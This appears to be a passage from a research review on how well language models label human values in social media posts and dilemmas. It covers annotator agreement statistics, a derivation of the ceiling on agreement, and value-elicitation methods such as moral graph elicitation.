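Several studies report that a language model labels values better than a human annotator does. *Alexandria* (Kolluri, Su and colleagues, 2025) presents a browser extension that reorders a Twitter feed by values the user selects from a library of 78. The researchers tested their labelling model on 12 values, with 30 posts for each and five annotators. On a scale from 0 (not present) to 2 (strongly present), the model's labels differed from the annotators' average by 0.45, while a typical annotator's labels differed from the average of the other four by 0.61. The researchers had already removed values that depended heavily on the reader, which should have made agreement easier for both the model and the annotators.

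Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, made the same comparison for GPT-4o on 4,562 of Epstein and colleagues' posts. The model was off by 0.95 points on the 7-point scale, and a single annotator was off by 1.07. Poole and Jahanbakhsh cite these results to support their relevance labeller.

The model's advantage comes largely from scoring answers against an average. Suppose five people rate how much a post expresses humility, and give it 0, 0, 3, 6 and 6. Their average is 3, so a model that answers 3 has no error. The people who answered 0 or 6 are each 3.75 points away from the average of the other four, so the average human error is 3 points. The model has a much lower error than the average person, although only one of the five gave the same rating and the other four saw either no humility or a great deal.

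The comparison also gives the model a small advantage. The model is compared with the average of all the annotators, while each annotator is compared with the average of the others, which is slightly less stable because it includes one fewer rating.

Epstein and colleagues found the opposite when they compared GPT-4o with individuals. The model's ratings correlated with a person's at 0.165, which was worse than the 0.20 between two people. The two findings are compatible because Jahanbakhsh and colleagues measured the distance from an average in points, while Epstein and colleagues measured whether the model put the values in the same order as one reader did. Also, only Jahanbakhsh and colleagues included worked examples in the prompt. Epstein and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o on the 600 posts, out of a random 1,000, on which people had agreed most. That raised the correlation to 0.294,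 about as good as averaging the ratings of eight or more other people.

A label can be close to the consensus and still be wrong. All the annotators in Epstein and colleagues' study lived in the United States, and averaging the judgements of people with similar backgrounds preserves any blind spots they share. Averaging also gives little weight to a reader in an unusual position. If four in five judges never think of retaliation, a model can match the consensus on the friend's dilemma by leaving out security, which would be a poor result if her visa depends on her job.

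Imperfect labels can still be useful when they are applied to many posts. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues showed 141 people two versions of their own Twitter feed, one in its usual order and the other ranked by a value the person held strongly. People picked the value-ranked feed 76 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. The rate was about 90 per cent for caring but only 47 per cent for interpersonal conformity, which means avoiding upsetting others. Each feed contained 20 posts, so a few wrong labels did little harm. A wrong label matters more when someone asks for advice about a single dilemma, because there are no other labels to offset it.

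### The ceiling on agreement

When people disagree, even an ideal labeller can't match all of them. A simple model shows how far it could get. Suppose a rating X is the sum of a consensus part T, which every rater shares, and a personal part E, which is unrelated to T and to other raters' personal parts:

X = T + E

When the ratings are scaled to have a variance of 1, the correlation between two raters' ratings equals the variance of T, because T is all the ratings have in common. If that correlation is 0.4, T has a variance of 0.4 and a standard deviation of √0.4.

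Now take a perfect predictor of the consensus, which always outputs T. Its correlation with one rater is the covariance of T and X, which is 0.4, divided by the product of their standard deviations:

0.4 / (√0.4 × 1) = √0.4 ≈ 0.63

A labeller that correlates with individuals at 0.6 is therefore close to the best possible in this case, even though 0.6 sounds mediocre. Comparing it with the average of several raters raises the limit, because their personal parts partly cancel out:

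| Raters in the average | Correlation of one more person with the average | Correlation of a perfect consensus predictor with the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| 20 | 0.61 | 0.96 |

By the same calculation, doing better than a single human annotator is a low bar, because annotators disagree so much. One person's ratings correlate with T at 0.63, so a model needs only a correlation above 0.63 to do better. A model at that level still leaves 60 per cent of the variation in the consensus unexplained.

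The formula gives a ceiling of about 0.45 for the correlation of 0.20 that Epstein and colleagues found between two people. The formula fits their data only roughly, because they calculated rank correlations within each post and many of the ratings were tied at 0. Still, it suggests that their fine-tuned model, at 0.294, could have scored higher without any information about the person it was compared with.

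A model that has information about the person can exceed this ceiling, because the personal part of a rating may contain a lasting view as well as passing moods and slips. If a rater who repeats the task correlates with herself at 0.7, then 0.4 of the variance is shared with everybody, 0.3 is her own lasting view and 0.3 is noise. A predictor that captured both the consensus and her lasting view would correlate with her ratings at √0.7, or about 0.84.

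Epstein and colleagues tried to capture some of that settled view. Each participant rated 25 extra examples, chosen because people tended to disagree about them. A second program combined these ratings with the fine-tuned model's to predict what that person would see in a new post, and the correlation rose from 0.294 to 0.334. This gain of 0.04 from personal information was smaller than the 0.13 gained from learning the consensus.

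Dobrinoiu and colleagues found a larger personal effect in their small study. They gave a language model ten examples of how an annotator had labelled the sentiment, emotion, argument and topic of texts, including the text in question. The model's average score for predicting the values that person would name rose from 0.22 to 0.35, where 1 is perfect. The near-zero agreement between the five annotators was therefore not due only to random variation.

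Researchers have to ask the same person more than once to tell a settled view from noise, but they seldom do. In the study of stated values and choices by Huang and colleagues, people often changed their answers even within a single session. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) describes a longer test, in which participants decided which of two patients should receive a kidney. They answered the same questions in ten sessions over two weeks, with only the order changing. The researchers worry that a tool trained on one round of answers may not fit the views the same people hold a few days later.

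### Asking people about values in context

The labelling studies give people a general list of values, whereas *Axies* (Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues, 2021) has people draw up a list for a particular context. Annotators read opinions that members of the public have written on a subject and note the values they find behind them. Language software guides them through the collection of opinions systematically. *Axies* presents this as a way to make the abstract task of naming the values at stake more manageable.

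Six annotators produced lists for two contexts, Covid-19 measures and sustainable energy, and two policy experts and 52 crowdworkers assessed the results. A longer evaluation by Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues (2022) used 72 crowdworkers and added a comparison with Schwartz's values. The new lists were more specific to their contexts and more suitable for labelling texts. The researchers concluded that the lists didn't depend on who made them, though six annotators is a small sample for that conclusion.

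This could explain part of the poor agreement in Dobrinoiu and colleagues' study, whose annotators applied a general list to opinions about energy. A reader may be unsure whether a wish for locally owned wind turbines is self-direction, security or universalism, but would have no trouble with a label such as "local control". Nobody has reported how well annotators agree on the same texts using each kind of list, so this remains a guess. *Axies* also identifies only which values matter in debates about energy, not which should prevail when two of them conflict.

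Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, address that further question. Their method, moral graph elicitation, collects judgements about which value is wiser in a given context. It works as follows:

1. A participant reads a request that someone might send to a chatbot, such as a Christian girl asking what to do about a possible abortion.
2. An interviewing chatbot asks what a good answer should take into account, and what the participant paid attention to when making important choices of their own.
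3. The chatbot condenses this into a "values card" with a title and a short list of things to attend to.
4. Participants compare pairs of cards and judge which is wiser for that request.
5. A program joins the cards into a graph, in which each link leads from one card to another that people consider wiser in that context.

The cards are meant to be more concrete than words like "freedom" or "tradition". They also exclude purely practical criteria, such as whether a restaurant is open. Wanting an intimate restaurant for a reunion with an old friend does reflect a value.

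One value is defined as wiser than another in a context if a person who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the other. This can happen because the wiser value captures what was important about the other, or because it balances the other with further concerns. For the friend's dilemma, two invented cards might be "stand by people who stood by me" and "give him a fair chance to put it right before others suffer for it". A participant might consider the second wiser because it keeps the loyalty in the first and adds fairness to colleagues.

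Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method on a representative sample of 500 Americans, using three deliberately divisive requests. 89.1 per cent felt the process represented them well, and 89 per cent thought the final graph was fair even if their own value hadn't come out as wisest. On abortion, values from women who had sought advice about it themselves often ranked at the top, although the researchers hadn't designated anyone as an expert.

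These are good results for a procedure that has to be acceptable to people who disagree. They don't show that the winning values lead to better advice, because the researchers left the training of a model on the graph for later work. The chatbot's wording of the cards may also have influenced which ones seemed wise, and three requests are a small sample of the contexts an assistant encounters.

In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) ask what people's own communities consider important. Their dataset, Re³Culture, covers more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. The researchers used evidence such as length of residence, language and family background to check that participants had a lasting connection to the community. They also recruited across ages, genders, and regions or ethnic groups.

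The researchers collected candidate questions from chatbot logs and earlier datasets and filtered them with GPT-5.2. Participants then rated each question from their community's perspective. If they gave a question at least 4 for cultural importance, for realism, and for how much their community's view would differ from others', they stated which values should take priority and gave a response. The dataset contains more than 6,000 answered questions, along with value questionnaires from the same participants.

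The questionnaires only weakly predicted the priorities people stated in particular situations, and those priorities could reverse from one topic to another. This directly supports the idea that an agent needs more than a fixed profile. People also reached similar answers from different value priorities, just as the office worker's visit to the gym could have several explanations.

The differences Yao and colleagues found are probably larger because both the GPT-5.2 filter and the participants kept questions on which cultures seemed likely to differ. The results may therefore not carry over to ordinary requests. Judging as a member of a community is also different from judging for oneself. A participant can report that people around her put family duty first while privately thinking they are wrong, so an agent that serves her needs to represent whether it has learned her community's values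 or her own.

### Matching people's choices or their standards

Supporters of the descriptive standard can point out that researchers can check their claims against behaviour. They can compare a simulated reviewer's star rating with the real one, and no panel has to decide what is wise. People can say which values ought to count without having to act on them. Nearly everyone may agree that the friend should confront Dan, including many who would never do it. This argument is decisive for simulations, where the goal is to reproduce what people actually do.

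A description of what most people do isn't enough for advice, because the friend isn't sure that doing the same is good enough. The case for a normative standard is even stronger when people hand over the action itself. If the assistant can send the report, it could commit a lapse in her name that she might have regretted if she had done it herself.

Those who favour the descriptive approach can fairly reply that any claim about which values ought to be active depends on someone's judgement. Someone has to choose the judges, word the question and decide what to do when the answers conflict. Klingefjord and colleagues accept this, and argue that large groups of people must recognise the method for settling values as legitimate. Their findings on fairness are a start, but they come from 500 Americans, and an assistant used in many countries would need broader approval.

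When an assistant acts for a user, it also affects people who never chose it, and Poole and Jahanbakhsh's formula leaves out their interests. A panel that included people who had been in Dan's position or his honest colleagues' would be a better source of judgement than the friend's profile alone.

### What to do with disagreement between judges

Averaging treats disagreement between judges as error. The best argument for this is that an agent must eventually choose one action, and its developers need a stable target to test it against. Clearer definitions and more training for annotators can remove some confusion, and a panel's average is more reliable than any one member's rating. If developers keep every stray answer, they include those from people who weren't paying attention.

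Klingefjord and colleagues reply that averaging discards the most useful information. People often differ because they live in different circumstances, and an average doesn't show which value works in which circumstances. People's values also improve as they learn, so a method that looks for the middle will miss those who have learned most. This reply assumes that moral learning can be recognised. Their method relies on participants to judge which values are wiser, so if most participants share a prejudice, the graph may record it as wisdom.

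Epstein and colleagues give a different reason for keeping disagreement. They think readers can differ about a post without any of them being wrong, so a labeller should predict what each person would see in it. This suits people arranging their own feed, but it is less suitable for the friend's dilemma, where the danger of retaliation exists whether or not she has noticed it.

How much people disagree about hate speech can depend on how the labelling task is set up. In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) had 104 people judge how harmful ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender were. Before labelling, some of them talked with a chatbot about their own experience of the subject and received a short written summary of what they had said. They agreed with one another less than people who skipped this stage did (0.07 against 0.11, where 0 is chance), and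 their explanations drew more on personal experience.

The researchers think this brings out real differences that quick labelling hides. They may be right, but the conversation could also have led annotators to think that personal experience was supposed to matter. The researchers had chosen posts that people from different backgrounds would read differently, which makes the effect larger than it would be on ordinary material. Harm is not the same as a value like security, though the lesson about instructions probably applies to both. Annotators who hurry through a list will agree more, partly because they haven't thought about it.

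Not every disagreement reflects a difference in values. In *Do Differences in Values Influence Disagreements in Online Discussions?*, van der Meer, Jonker and colleagues (2023) estimated value profiles for Reddit users from 11.4 million comments, then checked whether pairs who disagreed in a discussion had less similar profiles than pairs who agreed. Most of the 100 combinations of topic and method favoured the conclusion that there was no difference. The profiles were rough, since they counted how often a user's comments touched on each value. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that two judges who differ about Dan care about different things, because one of them may just think that the company already knows.

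A developer who keeps each judge's answers and asks for reasons can postpone choosing between them. A simulation can draw on the whole spread of answers, so that some simulated employees report Dan and others don't. An adviser can tell the friend that people disagree and why. An assistant that can send the report itself has more reason to stop and ask her first when the judges disagree.
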